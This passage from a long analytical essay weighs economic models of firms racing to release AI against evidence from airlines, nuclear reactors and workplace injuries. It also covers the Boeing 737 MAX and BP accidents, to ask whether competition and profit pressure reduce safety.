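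If the danger is fairly low, both firms may release too early. At higher levels of danger, each may wait for the other to take the risk, and together they earn less than if both had released. At still higher levels, neither releases early, which also maximises their joint profit. The waiting at the middle levels is a failure only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would greatly harm society, the public is usually best served when nobody releases early.

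They also calculate that the firms' joint interest would match the public's if each firm were liable for the same fraction of the harm as it captures of the benefit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, for example, a firm should be liable for a quarter of the harm. This liability doesn't change the reward for being first, so two firms could still race each other.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) challenges the race models most directly. It considers a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the model gives bad advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. Both the supplier and the agencies can spend money to make the model safer. Tsoy finds that the competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit.

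In Tsoy's model, an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. That part of its reward for being safer would disappear if all the agencies acted together. The labs in Gan's model go too fast for the same reason, as each tries to take the prize from the others. Competition makes firms do too much of whatever wins customers, which is speed in Gan's model and safety in Tsoy's. Safety wins customers in Tsoy's model because accidents are frequent enough to affect an agency's costs.

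By Tsoy's formulas, if three agencies offer moderately similar services and doubling the data used for safety training halves the cost of accidents, each agency would use about 29% more safety data than would be best for the industry's profits. Adding competitors can still reduce safety. Unless the supplier made up the difference, each of five agencies would use about 17% less safety data than each of two, because lower profits would give them less reason to invest.

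The result does not cover catastrophes, and it is less reassuring about the supplier, which represents an AI lab. The supplier's safety work benefits every agency, but the supplier has to bargain with each one separately and cannot charge for the full benefit. Tsoy concludes that the supplier may spend too little on safety even though the agencies want a safer model and would together be willing to pay for one.

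## What the data say about competition, money and accidents

Most race models predict that competition makes firms less careful, but Tsoy's predicts that it can make them more careful. Accident records can show what happens in practice if researchers distinguish three kinds of pressure. An airline may face new rivals on its routes, have thin profits (perhaps only because fuel has become expensive), or be about to miss a profit target that its managers or investors have set. These pressures often occur together, but a monopoly can miss a target, and a company with many rivals can earn good profits.

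### Thin profits

Airlines suit this kind of research because they cannot easily hide a crash, and American ones have to disclose their finances. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the operating margins of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with the number of accidents each had in the following year. Operating margin is profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue. An accident counted if it killed or seriously injured somebody or substantially damaged the aircraft. Rose used the previous year's profits because an accident can itself reduce profits in the year it happens. She also allowed for flight length, foreign and Alaskan routes, and year-to-year changes in safety across the industry.

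A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a fairly typical difference, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect is small compared with the long-term trend. Rose estimated that accident rates fell by about 7% a year, so a drop in an airline's margin of this size would offset roughly one year of progress.

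On its own, the 7.4% figure falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The relationship became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. That comparison makes it unlikely that the whole effect comes from good managers, who might both earn profits and prevent accidents. The table uses the same comparison to show how accidents and incidents changed when an airline's margin rose by 7.6 points. Incidents are hazards that end without serious harm, such as a near miss in the air.

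| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 19% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Medium | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Large | 5% fewer (could be chance) | 6% more |

The differences between airlines of different sizes could be due to chance in the accident data but not in the incident data. Airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report, but if struggling airlines underreported theirs, they would look safer than they were, and the true relationship at small and medium airlines would be even stronger. To explain the differences, Rose suggests that the largest airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, watches them more closely.

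Airlines do not set the price of fuel, so fuel prices are another way to test whether financial pressure causes accidents. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, examined monthly figures for American airlines from 1990 to 2014. When fuel prices rose by 10%, the number of accidents and serious incidents three months later was 8% to 9% higher, or about one more every two months across the country. The effect is surprisingly large compared with Rose's. It was also statistically significant only at a delay of three months, which makes it more likely to be a coincidence. However, violations of workplace safety rules at airlines also rose after fuel prices did, which supports a real effect.

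Outside aviation, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and declined when cash flow increased. Together with Rose's results, this is fairly good evidence that firms become somewhat less safe when they are short of money, but it does not show that competition causes the shortage.

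### More rivals

Until 1978 the American government limited competition between airlines over fares and routes. Deregulation removed most of these limits but left the FAA's safety rules in place. If competition lowered safety, the accident rate should have risen above its earlier trend. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviews the evidence and finds little sign that it did. The accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, close to what the trend from 1955 to 1977 predicted. From 1987 to 1990 the rate was slightly above the trend, but four years are too few to tell whether that was chance.

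Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% on established airlines between the 1970s and the early 1980s, even though cuts in maintenance should have made such failures more common. A study of 42 jet engines, which Rose also describes, found that airlines waited longer between shop visits for maintenance after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the earlier maintenance may not have improved safety.

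Most studies found that new airlines had no more accidents per flight than established ones. Between 1979 and 1986, however, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 870,000 on 19 new airlines and about 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. The higher figure is based on only three fatal crashes, each on a different airline, so one more or one fewer would have changed it considerably.

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data and concluded instead that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. They worried that the industry's growth was outweighing improvements in safety. Accident counts include events that damage an aircraft but hurt nobody, as well as fatal crashes, so the accident rate could rise even as deaths became rarer.

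Deregulation was a single event, and much else changed in the same years. Stamolampros tested competition more directly by measuring how concentrated the domestic market was each month. A 1% rise in concentration, meaning less competition, was associated with about 3% fewer accidents and serious incidents. This fits the common argument, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. A national figure is also a poor measure of how many rivals an airline faces on a particular route.

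Cheaper flights may have saved lives by getting people to fly instead of drive, an effect separate from how airlines behave. One estimate is that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thinks that figure is far too high, but calculates that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year. That is more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

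The clearest case of new competition outside transport is the growth of Chinese exports. McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, found that injury rates at American manufacturers rose, particularly at smaller plants, as Chinese imports took more of their market. Imports also reduce profits, so the cause may again have been a shortage of money rather than competition itself. The distinction matters for policy because, if low profits cause the injuries, a competitive industry with healthy margins may be safe and a failing monopoly may be unsafe.

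### What a crash costs an airline

Competition could protect safety if customers abandoned dangerous companies. For airlines, Rose finds that the penalty for a crash is modest. In a sample of 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5% in two days, or about $12m in 1990 prices. Another study found a drop of 2.3% when the pilot was to blame. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of that loss.

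Before deregulation, a crash had almost no effect on how many people flew with the airline. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's passengers, mostly within two months. This estimate is based on 13 crashes and is only borderline statistically significant. If it is right, passengers began to avoid airlines that had crashes at about the time they gained more choice, which would count in favour of competition.

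Passengers avoid an aircraft only briefly after a crash, though. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and early reports linked the crash to the design of its hydraulics. Over the next two weeks, a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight on the routes studied avoided it. Within eight weeks, the aircraft's share of bookings had recovered to within 10% of its earlier level. Ordinary injuries to staff seem to harm firms even less, since the large Oregon firms with injury claims were more likely to survive than those without.

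### Profit targets

A profitable company can still be under pressure if it is about to miss its profit target. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* reports that the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was close to its profit target. The risk fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. The airlines had 915 accidents in those years, ranging from fatal crashes to a plane struck by a baggage cart. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

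Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without noticing. An airline far above its target has no need to take more risks, and one far below may see no point in doing so. Madsen does not think managers consciously decide to cut safety spending to reach the target.

Madsen's finding that airlines became safer as they fell further below their targets is hard to reconcile with the idea that the poorest airlines are the most dangerous. Rose assumed that accidents would rise or fall steadily with profits, so the analysis could not have detected a peak in the middle. The two studies also cover different periods and measure different things. For example, an airline with a low margin may be doing much better than it did last year.

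Caskey and Ozel (2017) found a similar pattern outside aviation in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. Stock market analysts forecast companies' earnings, and a company's share price may fall if it misses the forecast. Caskey and Ozel compared firms that met or just beat the forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured in the first group, against about one in 27 in the second, a difference of roughly 12%. The injury records covered 2002 to 2011 and came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

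The firms that missed their forecasts had worse results but fewer injuries, so poor earnings alone cannot explain the difference. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel cite earlier research which found that firms just above their forecasts are more likely to have adjusted their business to reach them. The extra injuries went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce most easily. The study did not assign targets to firms at random, but these two links make it more convincing that such adjustments contributed to the injuries.

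Attention from investors is not harmful in itself. Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. The danger seems to come from being just short of an important target, even without pressure from a competitor.

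### Reactors sold into competitive markets

American nuclear power offers a better comparison than airline deregulation because only part of the industry changed. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold roughly half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity at market prices. The rest stayed with utilities, and state regulators set those utilities' prices to cover their costs. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

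*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, which removes any trend common to both groups. It found that safety had improved at the sold reactors. Hausman's summary for a London School of Economics blog reports declines in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points with deregulation and the merging of reactors into larger fleets, according to NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*.

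Hausman's explanation is that a shutdown costs an independent owner far more than it costs a regulated utility. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so nearly every hour of operation earns a large profit. If a safety problem forces the reactor to stop, the owner loses that profit and also has to pay for repairs. A utility loses less if it can recover its costs through regulated prices.

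Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour and spends $10 of that on fuel. Each idle day costs the owner $720,000. In the earlier example, a $4m safety programme was worth only $1.5m a year to an owner who could lose no more than $300m in an accident. If the programme also prevented three and a half days of lost running time a year, it would save another $2.5m, and the owner would break even. The owner would then have no financial reason to reject the programme, but would still be ignoring most of the harm that a disaster would do to other people.

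Hausman stresses that this incentive depends on a strict regulator. An owner who could keep running a damaged reactor would lose nothing by neglecting it until it broke. She also warns that the owner of a plant close to permanent closure might skip repairs, since there is little future profit to protect. The same incentive also gives an owner who loses $720,000 a day while a reactor is down more reason than a utility to put off a voluntary shutdown for an inspection.

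Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of Hausman's main measures, after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. The improvement became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. The typical sale took place in 2001, so an improvement that depends on data from seven and eight years later is weak evidence that the sales reduced shutdowns. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*, in the same issue of the journal.

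Even if Lei and Tsai are right, they did not find the decline in reactor safety that critics had predicted from the sales. Judging by the events researchers could count, markets probably did no detectable harm and may have done some good. Other countries may differ. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, finds large and lasting differences between countries in how reliably reactors run, with American ones well ahead of those in most other rich economies. The American experience may therefore depend partly on conditions that a country cannot create by opening its electricity market.

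### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

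Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out the player's whole payoff from the game. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices.

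The first failure may be partly due to the rules of the game. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose safety earn 59 points each. A player who makes a single unsafe choice against a safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 when it is 90%. One unsafe step is therefore about equally tempting in both groups.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these results, covering 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The strongest pattern was imitation. When both players had been safe and were level, a rival's switch to unsafe development was associated with 80% to 90% higher odds that the player would choose it in the next round.

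The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step of a player's lead in one version of the analysis and about a fifth lower in another. Only the first result was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048, against 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more inclined to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han say that the associations do not isolate cause and effect, so the word "drives" in their title is too strong.

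The experiment also cannot show whether competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. It needed a comparison group who played alone or for a prize that did not depend on finishing first. The results are still a reason to look for imitation in real races. If companies do copy each other's shortcuts, a rule that stops the first shortcut may prevent several more.

### Rare catastrophes

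These studies all measure fairly common outcomes, such as injuries, unplanned shutdowns and mostly nonfatal accidents. Even fatal airline accidents were too rare for precise estimates in Rose's study, at about one per carrier every six years, and reactor disasters are much rarer.

Suppose that 50 reactors moved into competitive markets and ran for 20 years each. At the NRC's estimate of a 0.03% yearly chance of a meltdown per reactor, there would be a 74% chance of no meltdowns. If competition had doubled the risk, that chance would still be 55%. A record without meltdowns would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled. It would be strong evidence only against a very large increase, since the chance of such a record would be 5% at ten times the original risk.

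Researchers therefore have to use smaller events as a stand-in. The 2010 survey of nuclear plants suggested that injury rates are a poor guide to process safety, so Hausman's measures are probably a better guide to the risk of a meltdown than the studies of forecasts, debt and imports are to the risk of an explosion.

Every measure of this kind can also mislead when a company is under pressure to keep operating. If a reactor's owner postpones an inspection that would require a shutdown, the plant records more hours of operation and, for a time, perhaps no more unplanned stops. A researcher relying on those figures would think the plant was doing well, even if a crack that the inspection would have found was still growing.

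## Accidents traced to cost and competition at Boeing and BP

Because accident inquiries obtain emails, minutes and budgets, they can sometimes show how commercial pressure reached the person who made a dangerous decision, which statistics on airlines and reactors cannot do. Critics of cost-cutting cite Boeing and BP more often than almost any other company. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. BP had an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Documents written at the time record money or the schedule as the reason for some of the decisions behind these accidents. Investigators inferred the reason for other decisions afterwards, which is much weaker evidence.

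### Airbus and the decision to update the 737

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, announced the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised to burn up to 15% less fuel. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing responded. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that the right answer was probably a new small aircraft. That spring, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus.

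In July American ordered 260 Airbuses, half of them A320neos, and agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s if Boeing built them. Boeing announced the new model, later called the 737 MAX, in August. The story of the telephone call comes from the *New York Times*, but Albaugh's reversal and American's order are on record, so competition almost certainly changed Boeing's plan.

One industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10bn and new engines for the 737 about $3bn. Boeing could have afforded either, since it spent $43.1bn on share buybacks and $17.4bn on dividends between 2013 and 2019. The small airlines in Rose's study had more accidents when their profits were low, but Boeing was short of time rather than money, and it was about to lose customers.

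Updating an old aircraft is not dangerous in itself, and Airbus had just done the same. But the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft flew. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

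### The promise of no simulator training

Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee's staff that this was a "design objective". In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1m off the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200m and nearly $400m. One credit-rating agency estimated that Boeing made $12m to $15m on each MAX, and the rebate would have taken 7% to 8% of that. Boeing also used the promise of no simulator training to sell the aircraft to other airlines. It announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator, two years before the FAA decided the question.

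The committee obtained documents on several decisions that kept costs or training down:

| Date | What Boeing did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics | To lower the programme's cost |
| 2013 | Rejected an engineer's request for a second, computed measure of airspeed | Cost, and the risk to the training goal |
| June 2013 | Planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system | To avoid cost, closer scrutiny by regulators and more training |
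| 2013 | Asked the FAA to excuse the MAX from having a modern system for displaying faults to pilots | Installing it would be impractical and expensive |
| August 2017 | Put off repairing an alert that did not work on most MAXs until 2020 | To combine the repair with the launch of a later version |

The plan of June 2013 is the clearest case because the people who made it recorded their motive. They wrote in the minutes that if Boeing presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

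In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 told colleagues that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. That December, after persuading airlines that they did not need it, he wrote that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". By then the FAA had provisionally approved training without a simulator, so the messages show how he saw his job but cannot explain the earlier design decisions. Prosecutors later charged him with deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

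### One sensor

The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down and could do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

Boeing had several warnings about MCAS. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, whereas federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four. He described the result as "catastrophic". In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, an engineer again raised the danger of faulty readings, but colleagues dismissed the concern.

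Between those last two warnings, on 30 March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Teal later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. Engineers did not repeat their analysis of what would happen if a part failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

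In its findings, the committee cites no document showing that anyone chose a single sensor to save money or time. The training goal gave Boeing's staff a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, which may explain why nobody reconsidered the use of a single sensor. However, engineers who sincerely believed that pilots would react in four seconds could have made the same mistake without a deadline. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new software. The documents support this for pilot training and Boeing's description of MCAS to the FAA, but much less for the choice of sensor.

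### Oversight by Boeing's own engineers

The FAA had to certify the MAX before it could fly commercially. Like regulators in other countries, the FAA uses delegated oversight, in which a company's own staff do some of the regulator's checks. It has done this for more than 50 years because it has few engineers and manufacturers know their products better. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2005, selected Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, checked Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing still paid them.

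The FAA intended to delegate low-risk matters to Boeing and keep the critical ones. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 Boeing's staff were handling 79 of 91 tasks.

Information about MCAS then did not reach the FAA. The House committee found that at least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, and found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The committee accepted that not every such failure to inform the FAA broke a rule. Boeing said it was not required to share the documents that recorded the test.

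In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about pressure from the company. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey preceded the 737 MAX crashes, so hindsight cannot have influenced the answers, but nobody can tell whether Boeing's figures were unusual without the same survey from another manufacturer.

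FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who had objected to how the company protected the MAX's rudder cables and to the 787's lightning protection. The committee called this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it oversaw. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff drafted in 2020, 43% thought the agency delegated too much, though the staff knew about the crashes when they answered.

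Delegation alone does not explain the accidents. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. In early 2019 the FAA reviewed its approval of MCAS and found no violation of its regulations, although it noted doubtful assumptions about pilots' reactions. More government inspectors applying the same rules might therefore have approved the same aircraft, unless they had learned about the simulator test and asked what it meant.

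### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The following morning a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

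Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice that did not mention MCAS by name. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

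The House committee also describes pressure on the assembly line at Renton, near Seattle. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson testified that when he told the programme head that the armed forces would stop production over such problems, the programme head replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". This is one side's account of a private conversation. It also has little bearing on the Lion Air crash, because the faulty sensor was a replacement that a mechanic had fitted the day before.

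Boeing maintained that it had followed the FAA's certification rules. It blamed a supplier for the broken alert, although its own tests had missed the fault in 2015. It has since connected MCAS to both sensors, stopped it from activating repeatedly and recommended simulator training. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5bn to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The settlement attributed the misconduct to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. The committee placed much more of the responsibility on management.

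By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19bn, almost 50 times the largest rebate Southwest could have claimed at $1m an aircraft. Simulator training would have been far cheaper, so Boeing had badly misjudged the cost of safety even if it considered only its own interests. Investors were slow to correct this error, and Boeing's shares were higher nine days before the second crash, at $440, than three weeks before the Lion Air crash, at $383.

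### The door plug

After the crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation and ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel published its report in February 2024, after about a year of interviews, surveys and reading company documents. The panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Boeing had reorganised the unit that worked on the FAA's behalf so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

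The panel had finished most of its work by 5 January 2024, when a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The plug filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need, and the four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Workers at Renton had opened the plug to repair some rivets, and nobody recorded the job, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

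In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for factory staff to follow the procedure for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated breaches of that procedure. Factory staff had told investigators that they felt pressure to work too fast, but the NTSB did not name production pressure in its statement of the cause. Pierson's warning about the same factory fits this accident better than it fits the crashes, although either rushed work or poor training can lead to missing bolts.

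The clearest document on pressure at Boeing after 2019 comes from the FAA, which in September 2025 proposed fining the company $3.1m for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. According to the agency, a Boeing employee pressed one of the company's delegated inspectors to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the inspector had found that the aircraft did not comply. The inspector's objection suggests that the inspection system partly worked. The proposed fine was about a quarter of what Boeing had once earned on a single MAX.

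The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing. After the door-plug accident, it limited production of the MAX to 38 a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAXs, but from late September 2025 it let Boeing issue them in alternate weeks. It also renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025.

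### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. For about three hours they pumped liquid into a tower without drawing any off, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, an old type of disposal vessel that vented straight into the air, and the vapour exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, all 15 people who died were in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum.

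The Board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco, the previous owner, and then by BP had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". BP's cuts are documented. CBS News reports that after the merger with Amoco, BP ordered its refineries to reduce fixed spending by 25%. Late in 2004, BP asked for another 25% cut for the following year. The refinery's manager argued that this was too deep and got less than half of it reversed.

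BP's own documents also link the cuts to the condition of the plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites a 2002 internal study that warned of a major accident and linked the refinery's problems to years of falling maintenance spending. A 2003 audit found that "the condition of infrastructure and assets is poor", and the key risks listed for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone".

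The cuts are harder to connect with the particular failures of that day. The best-documented link is the blowdown drum. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. The link to staffing is less certain. One control-room operator was running three units because the refinery had abolished a second post, and some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. More staff might have noticed the rising level, but operators had also overfilled the tower in most of the earlier start-ups the Board examined. By 2005 that was normal practice, an example of drift. The trailers seem to have stood near the drum because it was convenient for contractors and BP's rules allowed it.

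BP disputed the Board's conclusion about money. A spokesman quoted in *CSB*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, pointed out that BP's own investigation had not named funding and budget decisions as root causes. BP had co-operated with the Board and promised large investments in safety. Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, notes that the company disagreed with parts of the final report without saying which.

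A falling injury rate, which measured personal safety, had reassured BP's managers. In 2004 the refinery recorded the lowest rate in its history, about a third of the industry average. But three workers died there in major accidents that year. Leaks and other unplanned releases, a sign of failing process safety, had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an outside panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. It found that the company had not always provided enough resources, but said it lacked the information to determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. The panel was more cautious about motive than the Board.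 This difference matters more for assigning blame than for preventing accidents, because a budget can leave a safety project short of money without anyone intending it.

The workers' views were a more accurate guide to the danger than the injury rate. In the months before the explosion, consultants surveyed more than 1,000 people at Texas City and interviewed over 100. The consultants reported that they had never seen a site where so many workers felt they could die that day. Their survey found serious problems, unlike the one at Snorre A, which missed them a year before the blowout there. One reason may be that colleagues had just died at Texas City, so workers there knew that their usual practices were dangerous.

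Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, argued that other companies should give process safety as much attention and investment as they gave their financial controls, the Arizona Daily Star reports. The Board also faulted OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, for too little oversight. OSHA's head of enforcement replied that the agency had worked hard to direct its resources where it thought they were needed.

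### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later BP had a larger disaster in a different part of its business. In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploration well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had designed the well and was in charge of it, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom. The seal failed on 20 April. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and gas came up the well, exploded and killed 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

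The well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58m over budget, and the operation cost roughly $1m a day. A national commission appointed by President Obama reported in January 2011. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk, and judged that seven of them had saved time. Five of the nine show the pattern:

| Decision | Who made it | Did it save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralisers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the well so that cement flows evenly around it | BP, on shore | Yes |
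| Not waiting for the results of tests on the cement's stability | Halliburton and perhaps BP | Yes |
| Not checking the cement with instruments after pumping it | BP, on shore | Yes |
| Replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater before adding another cement plug | BP, on shore | Unclear |
| Not investigating further when the pressure test gave puzzling results | BP and perhaps Transocean, on the rig | Yes |

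The National Commission was careful not to assume that decisions that saved time were made for that reason. It wrote that many of the choices had saved the companies time and money "whether purposeful or not". Its chief counsel said in November 2010 that he had not seen a single case of someone consciously putting money ahead of safety.

One email comes close to showing that a manager refused equipment to save time. Halliburton had calculated that the well needed 21 centralisers, and BP had only six on the rig. Engineers arranged for 15 more, but the manager in charge of the well objected that installing them would take ten hours. At about $1m a day, that delay would have cost roughly $400,000. He also believed that the centralisers were the wrong type and could come loose in the well, which would have been a sound reason to refuse them. BP's engineers turned out to be mistaken about the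 type. The email shows that the manager was concerned about time, but not that he would have accepted the centralisers if they had been quicker to install.

BP's own investigation, published in September 2010, identified eight failures and divided responsibility for them among the three companies. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, assigned it 67% of the blame, and concluded that it had made many of its decisions out of a desire to save time and money. That conclusion carries more weight than a commission's impression because he had heard witnesses under cross-examination, but it is still an inference about motive. BP eventually put the total cost of the disaster at around $65bn.

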